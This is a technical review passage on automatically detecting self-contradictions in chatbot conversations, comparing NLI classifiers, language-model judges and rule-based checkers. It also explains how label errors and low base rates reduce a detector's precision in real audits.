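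The comparison puts the DECODE-trained detector at a disadvantage, however. Each bot produced 100 candidate replies to a question, and the team kept the one that an existing DECODE-trained detector scored as most contradictory. The consistent replies in the test are therefore ones that such a detector tends to mistake for contradictions. DECODE's own human-bot chats were not filtered this way, and on them the detector trained on all of DECODE scored 82.9%, against 78.7% for the one trained on chatbot replies. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because DECODE's training data and those chats both contain conversations between strangers. On both tests, the full DECODE detector scored at least 13 points lower on bots' own contradictions than on human-written ones.

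Most of the bots are also old. ChatGPT contributed 113 contradictions and 3,685 consistent replies, a contradiction rate of 3%, compared with 58% for Blenderbot 2. A detector trained on this collection learns mostly from the mistakes of weaker models, and Sato and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly on newer ones.

People also seem to find contradictions harder to identify in chatbot replies than in human-written ones. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.405 and 0.465. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 78.4% of cases for human-written replies, compared with 30.4% for chatbot replies.

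One reason is that bots write vaguely. In one conversation, a speaker reports having had a promising interview that day, and the partner asks how it went. The bot, answering as the speaker, says it must have gone well "because they called me back to set up an interview". If this is a second interview, the reply is consistent. If it is the same one, the reply contradicts the speaker's earlier statement that the interview had already happened.

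Part of the gap between 78.4% and 30.4% arises because the two pools contain different shares of real contradictions. DECODE's writers were trying to contradict themselves, so nearly every reply in that pool is a real contradiction. Most of the chatbot replies are consistent, and annotators sometimes mark them as contradictions by mistake. Suppose each annotator catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly marks 5% of consistent replies. If every reply is a contradiction, all three annotators flag 73% of the replies that at least one flags. If only a third are contradictions, that figure falls to 57%. This is still well above 30.4%, so vague wording probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

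### Conflicts that one pair of statements does not contain

Leaving out the user's questions can hide a contradiction, as with the bot that answered "Yes" when asked whether it had a dog, but it can also produce a false alarm. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks whether the bot likes noodles, and it answers, "I love to eat rice!" Asked whether it doesn't like noodles, it says, "I dislike!" Without the questions, the two answers look contradictory, but the bot has only said that it likes rice and dislikes noodles.

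Pronouns cause the same difficulty. If a user asks about a film and the bot says "I loved it", a later "I can't stand that film" contradicts a sentence that doesn't name the film. *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the bot's messages before comparing them, filling in what pronouns and omitted words refer to. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 6.5 points. Joint accuracy, which also requires the detector to find the contradicted statement, rose by 4.5 points. On 500 of Sato and colleagues' dialogues, one version of *VISTA* had an F1 of 1.6 out of 100 without the full conversation. Adding the conversation helped mainly by raising recall.

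Some contradictions don't involve an earlier statement by the bot at all. Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations between people and two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, each about 30 turns long with roughly one contradiction. They sorted what they found into three main types:

- **History contradiction** (54%) is a conflict with the earlier dialogue, which is the type that most audits look for.
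- **Role confusion** (18%) is a reply that would make more sense coming from the user. A bot says it is in its third year of junior high and asks, "and you?" The user only says "Emm", and the bot answers its own question: "Older than you, I'm in the third year of senior high."
- **Intra-sentence contradiction** (16%) is a reply that conflicts with itself. Asked whether it has children, a bot says, "No, I only have a daughter."

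Because real contradictions were rare, the team provoked more by having programs write follow-up messages that, for example, rephrased the user's question or asked about something already mentioned. In the resulting benchmark, CDConv, 4,351 of 11,660 short conversations contain a contradiction. The researchers trained Chinese versions of three encoders to sort replies into the three contradiction types or none. A RoBERTa detector given only the bot's two messages had an F1 of 63.4 on history contradictions, 46.5 on role confusion and 29.1 on intra-sentence contradictions.

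Giving it the whole conversation raised the first figure to 70.9 but lowered the other two slightly. The best results came from three classifiers in sequence, each given only the messages relevant to one type. Even then, F1 was 48.1 on role confusion and 33.0 on intra-sentence contradictions. These two types have far fewer training examples, which probably explains part of the gap.

Sentences that contradict themselves are rare in detectors' training data. Sato and colleagues found none in 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE. Seven of the eight bots they studied produced such sentences in 8% to 24% of their contradictory replies. One bot wrote that it had been to a place and that the place was in a country it had never been to. The eighth bot, ChatGPT, produced none in 50, so this type of contradiction may be disappearing as models improve.

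Detectors sometimes miss a contradiction even when they are given the right pair of statements. In CDConv, a bot agrees that it works "two or three hours a day" and then gives its working hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm. The best detector missed this, presumably because it couldn't subtract one time from the other. Shil and Samui argue that NLI models miss a changed number in two otherwise identical sentences because the shared words dominate, but again they didn't test a pairwise NLI model.

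### When the bot has a good reason to change its answer

A travel bot recommends a seafood restaurant, then says to avoid it after the user mentions a shellfish allergy. The two recommendations conflict, but repeating the first would have been much worse. A bot's statements can also conflict for good reason when a user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, or asks a bot that has just described itself as a computer program to play a pirate with thirty years at sea.

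A detector that compares only the bot's own statements cannot handle these cases, however well it is trained. The bot could make identical statements in two conversations, recommending the restaurant and later advising against it, while the user mentions the allergy in only one. The detector would receive the same input for both and must give them the same score. It could distinguish them only if the bot's reply explained the change, for example with "since you can't eat shellfish".

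Correcting a mistake is a less clear case. A bot that says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and later says it is Canberra without comment, has contradicted itself. If it first admits that it was wrong, it has withdrawn the earlier claim, and an auditor could reasonably decide not to count the change. Labellers need a rule for such cases. The rubric in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, forbids a model to replace a product recommendation with something totally different "without cause", and to shift its tone "unless prompted". Its rule on dietary and health advice has no such exception, so a literal reading would penalise a bot that changed its dietary advice on learning of an allergy.

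Two systems try to separate legitimate revisions from contradictions when scoring. Shil and Samui's evaluator, SKG-Eval, ignores facts that the user has asked to change. One of the six conversations they wrote to test its mechanisms contains a legitimate revision, but their table of scores by category omits that conversation. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) has the chatbot log every correction it accepts or resists. In the paper's example, the bot resists a user's correction to a high-confidence belief, then accepts it after the user supplies corroboration, so its next answer differs from its first. The scorer doesn't count this as a contradiction because the log shows an accepted correction. The rule requires such a log, which an outside auditor usually won't have.

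The closest thing to a proper test is UC-Bench, from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, though it covers users' requests rather than chatbots' statements. Each of its 300 cases ends with a new request, and a model has to decide whether that request fits the earlier ones, openly revises one of them, or silently conflicts with them. In one case, a user asks for a trip planned for a wife and children, and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show.

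Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 43% of the silent conflicts and GPT-5.5 recognised 11%. Both did much better on the other two categories, compatible requests and open revisions, where recall averaged about 80% for Claude and 85% for GPT-5.5. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, recognised 84% of the silent conflicts after training on 2,487 synthetic examples of the three categories. This suggests that a detector can learn the distinction when it can read the user's side of the conversation. It is still unknown whether a detector trained this way would also avoid flagging a chatbot's justified changes of mind.

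### Errors in the labels

All these measurements treat the human label as correct, but the base rate of contradictions depends on how many people must see one for it to count. In a preliminary experiment, Sato and colleagues had ten people judge each of 700 chatbot replies to randomly chosen questions, without selecting for contradictory replies. At least one person saw a contradiction in 27.7% of the replies, at least two in 9.6%, at least three in 4.7% and at least four in 1.6%.

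Most of the single votes may be mistakes. If each annotator independently marks 3% of consistent replies by mistake, 26% of consistent replies will get at least one vote out of ten, which is close to the observed figure. But only 0.3% will get three or more, so the replies with three or four votes are probably ones that attentive people can read in two ways.

Sentences that seem contradictory can be compatible once the reader imagines more context, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) show in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are both possible if Cassie fetches it for the whole office. The team studied 275 MNLI pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label among 100 annotators. That label received 62% of the votes on average and was never unanimous. The team chose these pairs because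 people disputed them, so typical NLI pairs should be clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, could explain away the conflict in about 62% of the 195 pairs that the language model acting as judge had also called contradictions.

Uncertainty about what a sentence refers to may be another source of disagreement. Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs from SNLI and MNLI that had 100 votes each, and found an ambiguous reference in nearly half. They conclude that this ambiguity makes annotators split between "contradiction" and "neutral", but their evidence is correlations between the vote counts for each label, which can't really show such a split. If nobody votes for "entailment", the other two counts always add up to 100, so they are perfectly negatively correlated whether annotators agree or split evenly.

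Wrong labels limit how well any detector can score. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies are real contradictions, and annotators miss 20% of these and wrongly mark 1% of the consistent replies as contradictory. They would label about 42 replies contradictory, 32 of them correctly. A perfect detector would flag all 40 real contradictions, but the annotators' mistakes would make its precision appear to be 80% and its recall 77%.

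Test sets often reduce this problem by leaving out disputed cases, as DECODE's does. Sato and colleagues dropped every reply that exactly one annotator had marked. CDConv kept its disputed cases but had a third annotator discuss them with the first two until they agreed, so the final labels don't show which cases were disputed. An audit of real conversations can't drop unclear replies in advance, so a detector will probably do worse there than its test accuracy suggests.

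## Do language-model judges do better than NLI classifiers?

The best language models probably do better than NLI classifiers, especially when they receive the whole conversation. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they usually had a higher F1, but small language models sometimes did worse. Most direct comparisons use documents rather than conversations.

A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose large language model that an auditor prompts to decide whether a reply is contradictory. The simplest version receives the whole dialogue, including the user's messages, and answers yes or no. Some systems split a reply into claims and have a language model check each one. Others use a language model only to turn replies into structured facts, and compare those facts using fixed rules.

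### The argument for a judge, and a check against people

Abdulhai and colleagues chose a language-model judge because they thought pre-trained classifiers might miss subtle contradictions. They argue that a large language model can use general reasoning and background knowledge to interpret what a speaker means, and that checking a line against a fixed reference is much easier than writing consistent dialogue over many turns. These arguments are reasonable, but the study doesn't test a classifier for comparison.

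The paper compares the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with people. Thirty annotators rated snippets of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and ratings of 4 or more counted as "consistent". The judge agreed with people 80.03% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 72.91% of the time. On line-to-line consistency, the measure closest to an audit of self-contradiction, agreement was 94.32% for casual chat and 89.77% for both simulated students and simulated patients.

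High agreement is easy to reach when most replies are consistent. If two annotators each mark a random 15% of snippets as inconsistent, they will agree with each other 74.5% of the time, but a useless judge that always answers "consistent" will agree with each of them 85% of the time. This can't fully explain the judge's higher agreement in the study, because Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is also higher for the judge (0.552, against 0.303 between people). But the study doesn't report how often the judge missed contradictions that people saw, which an auditor would need to know.

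### How VISTA checks a reply

*VISTA* checks replies one claim at a time. Its designers built it for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, so it compares each claim with a document as well as with the earlier conversation. For each reply, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model lists the claims in the reply, using the earlier dialogue to work out what pronouns refer to. The list includes implied claims. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew.
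2. The model marks a claim "verified" if the document or the stored claims from earlier replies directly support it, and "unverifiable" if they don't.
3. The model sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (such as opinions and personal experiences) and abstentions (such as "I don't know").
4. The program stores the verified and out-of-scope claims for checking later replies, and discards the rest.

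By default, the model receives the document and the stored claims in steps 2 and 3, but not the dialogue. This could cause the method to miss contradictions in an ordinary chat, where there is no document. If a bot says that a museum opened in 1990, the model may label the claim as lacking evidence, and the program will then discard it. If the bot later gives a different year, there will be no stored claim to compare it with.

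### What happened when the model received the dialogue

The VISTA team tested contradiction detection on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues from the chatbot replies that Sato and colleagues collected. They ran the default pipeline, the same pipeline with the full dialogue added to steps 2 and 3, and a judge that gives its verdict in a single pass. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

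| Model | Default pipeline, F1 | Pipeline with dialogue, F1 | Judge, F1 | Judge, accuracy | Judge, recall | Judge, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 78.2% | 63.6% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 | 69.8% | 74.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 | 53.4% | 94.4% | 87.6% |

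With GPT-5, the default pipeline found 38 of the 250 contradictions. Adding the dialogue raised that to 216, and the judge found 217. So GPT-5 could recognise most of these contradictions, but the pipeline had removed information it needed. *VISTA* gives the example of an assistant whose brother "lives out of town" in one claim and "lives in the city" in another. The conversation makes it clear that both claims are about the same brother, but in isolation they could be about two.

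Once the model has the dialogue, splitting replies into claims seems to help weaker models more than strong ones. The pipeline with dialogue was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the judge for every model except GPT-5. With GPT-5, the judge got 17 more of the 500 dialogues right, which is too few to settle which method is better. The stored claims also helped weaker models more. Without them, DeepSeek's F1 fell from 72.7 to 50.0, while GPT-5's fell by one point.

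Some of the pipeline's advantage may come from its prompts, which include worked examples, while the judge's prompt has none. Removing the examples cut the pipeline's accuracy from 81.7% to 70.2% in a separate test with DeepSeek on whether a document supported a reply. A judge with good examples might have closed much of the gap.

F1 can be misleadingly high when a judge flags almost everything. Llama 8B had an F1 of 67.0 as a judge, higher than DeepSeek's, with a recall of 94.4% and a precision of 51.9%. But it flagged 455 of the 500 dialogues, including 219 of the 250 consistent ones. Flagging every dialogue in a balanced test gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so the F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 66.7, only 0.3 points below Llama's. With the same model, the pipeline with dialogue had a much lower F1 but a higher accuracy, at 58.2%.

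The VISTA test doesn't include an NLI classifier, but Sato and colleagues' results on the same collection allow a rough comparison. Their best RoBERTa detector averaged 74.9% accuracy. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were more accurate as judges, but the other three language models were less accurate, despite being many times larger than the detector.

The samples differ, though, and the way Sato and colleagues selected replies probably makes the classifiers look worse than they would on ordinary replies. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so current models may do better.

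Another part of the VISTA study suggests that even a precise detector can do badly outside a balanced test. To make sure that annotators saw some contradictions, the team picked 20 conversations in which the DeepSeek pipeline had reported one. The annotators labelled 888 claims from these and 120 other conversations, and agreed on only eight contradicted claims, so they confirmed a contradiction in at most eight of the 20 conversations. On the balanced test, the default DeepSeek pipeline's precision was 94.6%. The two tests also differ in other ways. For example, claims in the annotated conversations could contradict the source document.

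### Direct comparisons on documents

*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison between NLI classifiers and language models, using policy documents and contracts. The system finds rules that conflict, such as two clauses that give different officials the final say on the same request. It first searches for pairs of clauses that might conflict, then has a language model check each pair along with the five clauses before and after each one. The team also tested the language models without the surrounding clauses, and tested DeBERTa, an NLI classifier, in their place.

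The table gives F1 scores on policies from a local government and a university. The team planted 100 contradictions in the government policies and 50 in the university policies.

| What checked the pairs | Local government | University |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (NLI), pair only | 0.611 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.1, pair only | 0.771 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Phi-4, pair only | 0.453 | 0.165 |
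| Phi-4, with surrounding clauses | 0.747 | 0.674 |

GPT-5.1 did better than DeBERTa even when both received only the pair, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from context. Adding context cut GPT-5.1's false positives on the local government policies from 29 to 5, while recall fell from 81% to 76%. Many of the false positives involved a general rule with an exception in a neighbouring clause. In a conversation, the user's messages can similarly provide context that shows two statements don't conflict.

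Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, did worse than DeBERTa without context. Its counts of true and false positives match those of the first stage exactly, so it apparently labeled every pair it received a contradiction, much as Llama 8B flagged nearly every dialogue. Most pairs here were harmless, so the problem was visible in the F1 score.

On a third set, 52 non-disclosure agreements with contradictions labelled by people, the best language model had an F1 of 0.921 and DeBERTa had 0.330. This gap exaggerates the difference between the models, because the language models checked pairs that the first stage had already selected, while DeBERTa scored every clause.

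*CLASH* also tests giving a language model a whole policy document and asking for all the contradictions in it. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%. An auditor who asks for every contradiction in a long conversation may have the same problem. Asking about one reply at a time is a much narrower task.

An NLI classifier, DeBERTa, seems to have failed even more badly in a study of scientific claims. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) gave DeBERTa and three language models the same five sentences of evidence for each of 2,035 claims. The evidence contradicted 152 of the claims. DeBERTa found 89% of these, but only 15% of the claims it marked as contradicted actually were. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 80% and 77%. Llama 3.1 8B found only 39% of the contradicted claims, and Mistral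 7B found 27%.

Much of DeBERTa's low precision came from the way the study combined its scores. The team added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities separately over the five sentences, giving more relevant sentences more weight, and ignored the neutral probability. They then divided each total by the sum of the two. If the weighted averages are 96% neutral, 2.5% contradiction and 1.5% entailment, the evidence barely supports or contradicts the claim. But contradiction still gets 2.5 / (2.5 + 1.5), or 62.5%, which is above the study's threshold of 52%.

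The effect was large because about half the claims, all from the CliniFact data set, had too little evidence either way. DeBERTa labelled 697 CliniFact claims as contradicted when none were. In the other data set, SciFact, every claim in the test was either supported or contradicted, and DeBERTa's accuracy was 74.3%, similar to the language models' 70% to 78%. Most pairs in a chatbot audit are neutral, so this scoring rule would be a very bad choice there.

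Two smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that an NLI model used to detect self-contradictions in legal documents had 81.6% recall and 37.3% precision, so nearly two in three of its flags were wrong. In *eTracer* (2026), two NLI models found 10 and 8 of 24 naturally occurring contradictions, while Qwen3-235B found 8 and GPT-4o found 7. With so few cases, these differences could easily be chance. The test also contains no consistent pairs, so a detector that flagged everything would have found all 24.

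### Checking facts by fixed rules

A language model can extract facts from a conversation, and a program can then compare them. The program always gives the same result for the same facts and can show which two conflict.

SKG-Eval, from Shil and Samui, turns each reply into triples such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism) and stores them in a graph. When a later reply produces (skipping breakfast, has no effect, metabolic rate), the program matches "metabolic rate" to "metabolism" because their meanings are close. It then reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95 because only one of the two relations contains a negation. Other rules check for opposite verbs, different numbers, and different values for something that can have only one.

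On the researchers' own six test conversations, SKG-Eval had an average F1 of 79.8, against 60.4 for a GPT-4o judge with the full history. Its lead was wider on negation (89 against 62) and changed numbers (71 against 47). But the test is small and built around SKG-Eval's own rules. The researchers acknowledge that the system may miss contradictions that depend on common sense or world knowledge. The stay-at-home mother who has no children might be one such contradiction.

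The looser rules can also penalise replies that contradict nothing. In one of the paper's worked examples, a bot that has been discussing breakfast and metabolism says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. SKG-Eval treats this as mild "semantic drift" and lowers the reply's logic score to 0.55. Under the paper's rules, a logic score below 0.60 caps the overall score at 0.40, which is a fail. However, the paper describes this reply as passing.

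Shil and Samui also tried replacing their contradiction rules with an NLI model. The correlation between the system's scores and human ratings of whole conversations' overall quality fell from 0.74 to 0.65, still slightly above the GPT-4o judge's 0.61. Because the ratings cover overall quality and the system also scores relevance and continuity, these figures don't show which method is best at finding contradictions.

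Fixed rules are best suited to chatbots with a narrow task and a database. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, use a program with six types of rule to check conversations with such chatbots. In their example, a user asks for Spanish food. The bot says there are three Spanish restaurants when the database lists two, then recommends a Lebanese one. One type of rule requires repeated mentions of the same value to match, and another requires any stated number of restaurants to agree with the database. A solver finds every combination of values that satisfies the rules, and the program checks whether the conversation matches one of them. If it doesn't, the program suggests the smallest correction.

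The team tested this on 108 conversations, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random. Accuracy was 91.6% when people had already annotated the values but 75.9% when GPT-4o had to extract them, so extraction caused much of the error. An auditor of a new chatbot usually won't have human annotations. Checking each turn separately gave 79.0%, even with the human annotations.

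Even 91.6% may be optimistic, because the team had used the same solver to help find and remove inconsistent conversations from the original data. The changed values also conflicted with the database, so the test provides little evidence about contradictions between two of the bot's own statements. It includes neither an NLI classifier nor a language-model judge.

### Price, prompts and missing scores

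Judges cost more to run than fixed rules, and the cost grows with the length of the conversation. Shil and Samui put the cost per 1,000 turns at $27.10 for a GPT-4o judge that receives the full history, $12.40 for one that receives only the latest turn, and $0.71 for SKG-Eval.

The number of calls a method makes affects its cost as much as the price per call. For a conversation with 40 replies, a judge that compares every pair, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues use, must give 780 verdicts. A judge that receives the whole history gives only 39, though each prompt is longer. *VISTA* makes calls for individual claims, and the replies its annotators studied contained 3.9 claims on average. *VISTA* took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes per conversation, depending on the model.

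Using a cheaper language model can reduce the cost of judging. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on pairs of conversations, one of which had a planted flaw. Self-contradiction was one of seven types of flaw, and a judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation and named both the turn and the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but Gemma 4 31B, an open model, beat several expensive models at $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of Gemini's price. An auditor could also save money by using an NLI model with a low threshold to pick out suspicious replies and sending only those to a judge, but contradictions that the NLI model missed would never reach the judge.

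An auditor can also require the two models to agree. When Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues counted a claim as contradicted only if both DeBERTa and Qwen3 8B labeled it that way, precision rose from 0.77 for Qwen alone to 0.85, and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.71. That could suit an auditor who has little time to check false alarms.

A judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt, and *LegalWiz* lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of judges, along with overconfidence. Rewording the prompt doesn't always fix a poor judge. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, adding hints, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. An auditor who switches to the newest version of a model halfway through a study is therefore changing the judge, and may be making it worse.

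The choice of judge can affect a comparison between chatbots too. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 21 judges when GPT-5.5 had written the conversations, but seventh when Opus 4.7 had written them. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. These judges seem to be better at finding flaws that their own model planted. A simple preference for their own writing wouldn't explain the result, because both conversations in each pair came from the same model. If the judges are also better at finding contradictions that their own model produces naturally, a judge could make a chatbot built on the same model look less consistent than its rivals.

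Finally, many judges return only labels. Abdulhai and colleagues ask for 0 or 1, and the language models in *CLASH* give a verdict with "high" or "low" confidence. An auditor who gets too many false alarms from an NLI model can raise the threshold. With a yes-or-no judge, the auditor can't do this, or rank the flags to check the most likely contradictions first.

An auditor can get a graded score from a judge by asking for a number from 0 to 100, using the probability the model gives to the word "yes", or repeating the question and counting the answers. Repeating the question multiplies the compute needed, and some providers don't reveal word probabilities. The numbers a judge states may cluster around a few values, leaving many replies tied.

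## Why does precision collapse when contradictions are rare?

False alarms come only from consistent replies, so the more of these an audit covers for each contradiction, the larger the share of its flags that are wrong. A balanced test set has one consistent reply per contradiction, while a real conversation may have a hundred or more. A detector can therefore have a precision above 90% on the test set and be wrong about most of the replies it flags in real conversations, even if it distinguishes contradictions from consistent replies equally well in both.

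### The formula

Suppose an auditor checks *N* replies at a fixed threshold. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *A* the false-alarm rate. There are *bN* contradictions, and the detector flags *bRN* of them. There are (1 − *b*)*N* consistent replies, and it flags (1 − *b*)*AN* of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*A*)

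The table gives the precision of three detectors that all have 80% recall but differ in their false-alarm rates.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 64.0% | 89.9% |
| 4% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 76.9% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 44.7% |

On a balanced set, the three detectors' precisions are within ten points of each other. At a base rate of 1%, the best is six times as precise as the worst. A balanced test therefore hides the differences that matter most to an auditor looking for rare contradictions.

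The ratio of right flags to wrong ones is *R*/*A* multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*). The detector in the first column flags contradictions at eight times the rate it flags consistent replies, so on a balanced set it produces eight right flags for each wrong one. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 consistent replies per contradiction, and the ratio falls to 8 to 99.

Better recall hardly helps when contradictions are rare. If that detector caught every contradiction, its precision at a base rate of 1% would rise from 7.5% to only 9.2%. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 13.9%. With recall still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.81% for most of its flags to be right.

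F1 falls along with precision, from 0.84 on the balanced set to 0.14 when only 1% of replies are contradictions. Accuracy rises from 85% to 89.9%, because the detector is better at identifying consistent replies than contradictions.

### The same detector at different base rates

The formula predicts precision at a new base rate only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that neither depends on the base rate, since recall is measured only on contradictions and the false-alarm rate only on consistent replies. But both can change if the cases change, for example if the consistent replies in real conversations are harder to judge than those in the test.

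Jin and colleagues' results show the effect of changing only the base rate. They relabelled the dialogues in DECODE's human-bot test set, checking every bot reply against the bot's earlier ones, and found 453 contradictions among 1,889 replies, a base rate of 24%. They then made a balanced version by keeping all 453 contradictions and sampling 453 of the consistent replies. The utterance-based detector, without their rewriting step, had a recall of 70.6% on both versions because the contradictions were the same. Its precision was 89.4% on the balanced version and 73.2% on the full set. Using the false-alarm rate from the balanced version, the formula predicts a precision of 72.7% on the full set.

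Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, show a much larger drop, using financial data. Their detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars show which announcements really took place. The team ran the detector on three sets of dates:

| Dates scanned | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
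|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation reports) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who averaged the detector's results on the first two sets would have expected a precision of 95.5% on the third. The formula gave 17.7%, but it used the recall measured on the third set, which nobody would know in advance. Recall varied from 90% on Federal Reserve dates to about 66% on the inflation dates. With the average recall from the first two sets, the formula would have given about 20%, which is still close.

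The detector was poor, with a false-alarm rate of about 36%. It was impossible to measure that rate on the Federal Reserve dates because every one of them had an announcement. It would likewise be impossible to measure false alarms on a chatbot benchmark made up only of contradictions.

The base rate also accounts for some of the low precision on RefNLI, where only about one pair in fifteen was a contradiction. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the T5 model's precision on a balanced set would have been about 73% instead of 16%.

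### DECODE's raw conversations

Nie and colleagues also tested their detectors, at the default threshold of 0.5, on the raw human-bot conversations from which the balanced set was drawn. These 764 dialogues contain 8,933 utterances, of which 381 are contradictions. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the other figures.

| Detector and training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
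|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance-based, DECODE | 23.94% | 74.28% | 36.21% | 87.16% | 18.8% |
| Utterance-based, ANLI (round 3) | 22.52% | 41.73% | 29.26% | 76.36% | 11.4% |
| Utterance-based, Dialogue NLI | 16.32% | 65.09% | 26.09% | 79.29% | 26.6% |
| Whole history, DECODE | 17.05% | 50.13% | 25.45% | 73.40% | 19.4% |

The best detector found 283 of the 381 contradictions but also raised about 900 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong despite its respectable AUROC.

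The false-alarm rates depend on how many replies the detectors checked. The paper's figure of 95.73% accuracy for never flagging anything is based on all 8,933 utterances, but the detectors checked only the bots' replies. The paper doesn't report how many of those there were, but we can estimate the number from other figures. With 283 correct flags and a precision of 23.94%, the best detector must have raised about 1,182 flags. A chart puts its flag rate on bot utterances at 22.9%, which implies about 5,165 bot utterances. That is more than half of the 8,933, which is odd for a chat between two speakers taking turns, but the same calculation for two other detectors gives almost the same number, so an error is unlikely.

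With about 5,165 replies checked, the base rate is 7.4%, not 4.3%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 92.6% accurate, still better than the best detector's accuracy of about 81%.

### How much of the fall is due to rarity?

The best detector was 84.69% accurate on the balanced human-bot set. Nie and colleagues don't report its precision there, but we can infer it. The set's 382 contradictions come from the same conversations as the 381 in the raw data, so recall should be about the same in both, 74.28%. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of recall and the share of consistent replies that the detector correctly labels as consistent. That share must therefore be 2 × 84.69 − 74.28 = 95.1%, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and a precision of about 94%.

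| | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced human-bot set (inferred) | 50% | 4.9% | 94% |
| Raw base rate, false-alarm rate unchanged (hypothetical) | 7.4% | 4.9% | 55% |
| Raw conversations | 7.4% | 18.8% | 24% |

Precision fell from 94% to 24%. The rarity of contradictions alone would have cut it to 55% (or to 40% with the base rate of 4.3%, which counts the users' messages too). The rest of the fall came from a false-alarm rate nearly four times as high, which no correction for the base rate would have predicted. Rarity still had the larger effect, dividing the ratio of right flags to wrong ones by 12.6, while the extra false alarms divided it by 3.8.

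### Why there were more false alarms

One reason is that the balanced set contained some very easy cases. Jin and colleagues found that about a third of its consistent dialogues had only one bot message, so there was nothing for the bot to contradict. The utterance-based detector has no pair to score in such a dialogue and presumably never flags it. In the raw data, only the first bot message of each conversation, about 15% of the total, has no earlier bot message to contradict. Without these cases, the false-alarm rate would be about 7.5% on the balanced set and 22% on the raw conversations, which still leaves a threefold gap to explain.

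Some of the "false alarms" were probably real contradictions, or at least arguable ones. The 381 contradictions seem to include only replies that all three annotators called contradictory, because the detectors' flag rates on those replies exactly match their recall. If so, replies that only one or two annotators marked were counted as consistent. The best detector flagged 44% of the replies with one vote and 46% of those with two, far more than the 22.9% of bot replies it flagged overall. But in the balanced set, three annotators had verified each consistent case, which probably removed most of the doubtful ones.

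Other contradictions may never have been labelled. When Jin and colleagues had people check every bot reply in the test dialogues, they found 453 contradictions, at least 71 more than were originally labelled. If the raw conversations are missing labels at the same rate, they contain about 225 more contradictions. The detector's real precision would then be about 32% if it flagged these as often as it flagged replies with one vote, and 38% if it flagged them as often as the unanimous ones. These estimates are rough because the two teams used different labelling procedures, but they suggest that the published 24% is too low.

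Conversation length may matter too. The raw conversations have nearly seven bot messages each, while the relabelled test dialogues have fewer than four, and taking the highest score over more pairs produces more false alarms. But length probably isn't the main cause, because the same detector flagged only 5.5% of the users' messages, which came from the same conversations and had nearly as many earlier messages to conflict with. People write differently from bots, so the comparison isn't exact.

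### How often do chatbots contradict themselves?

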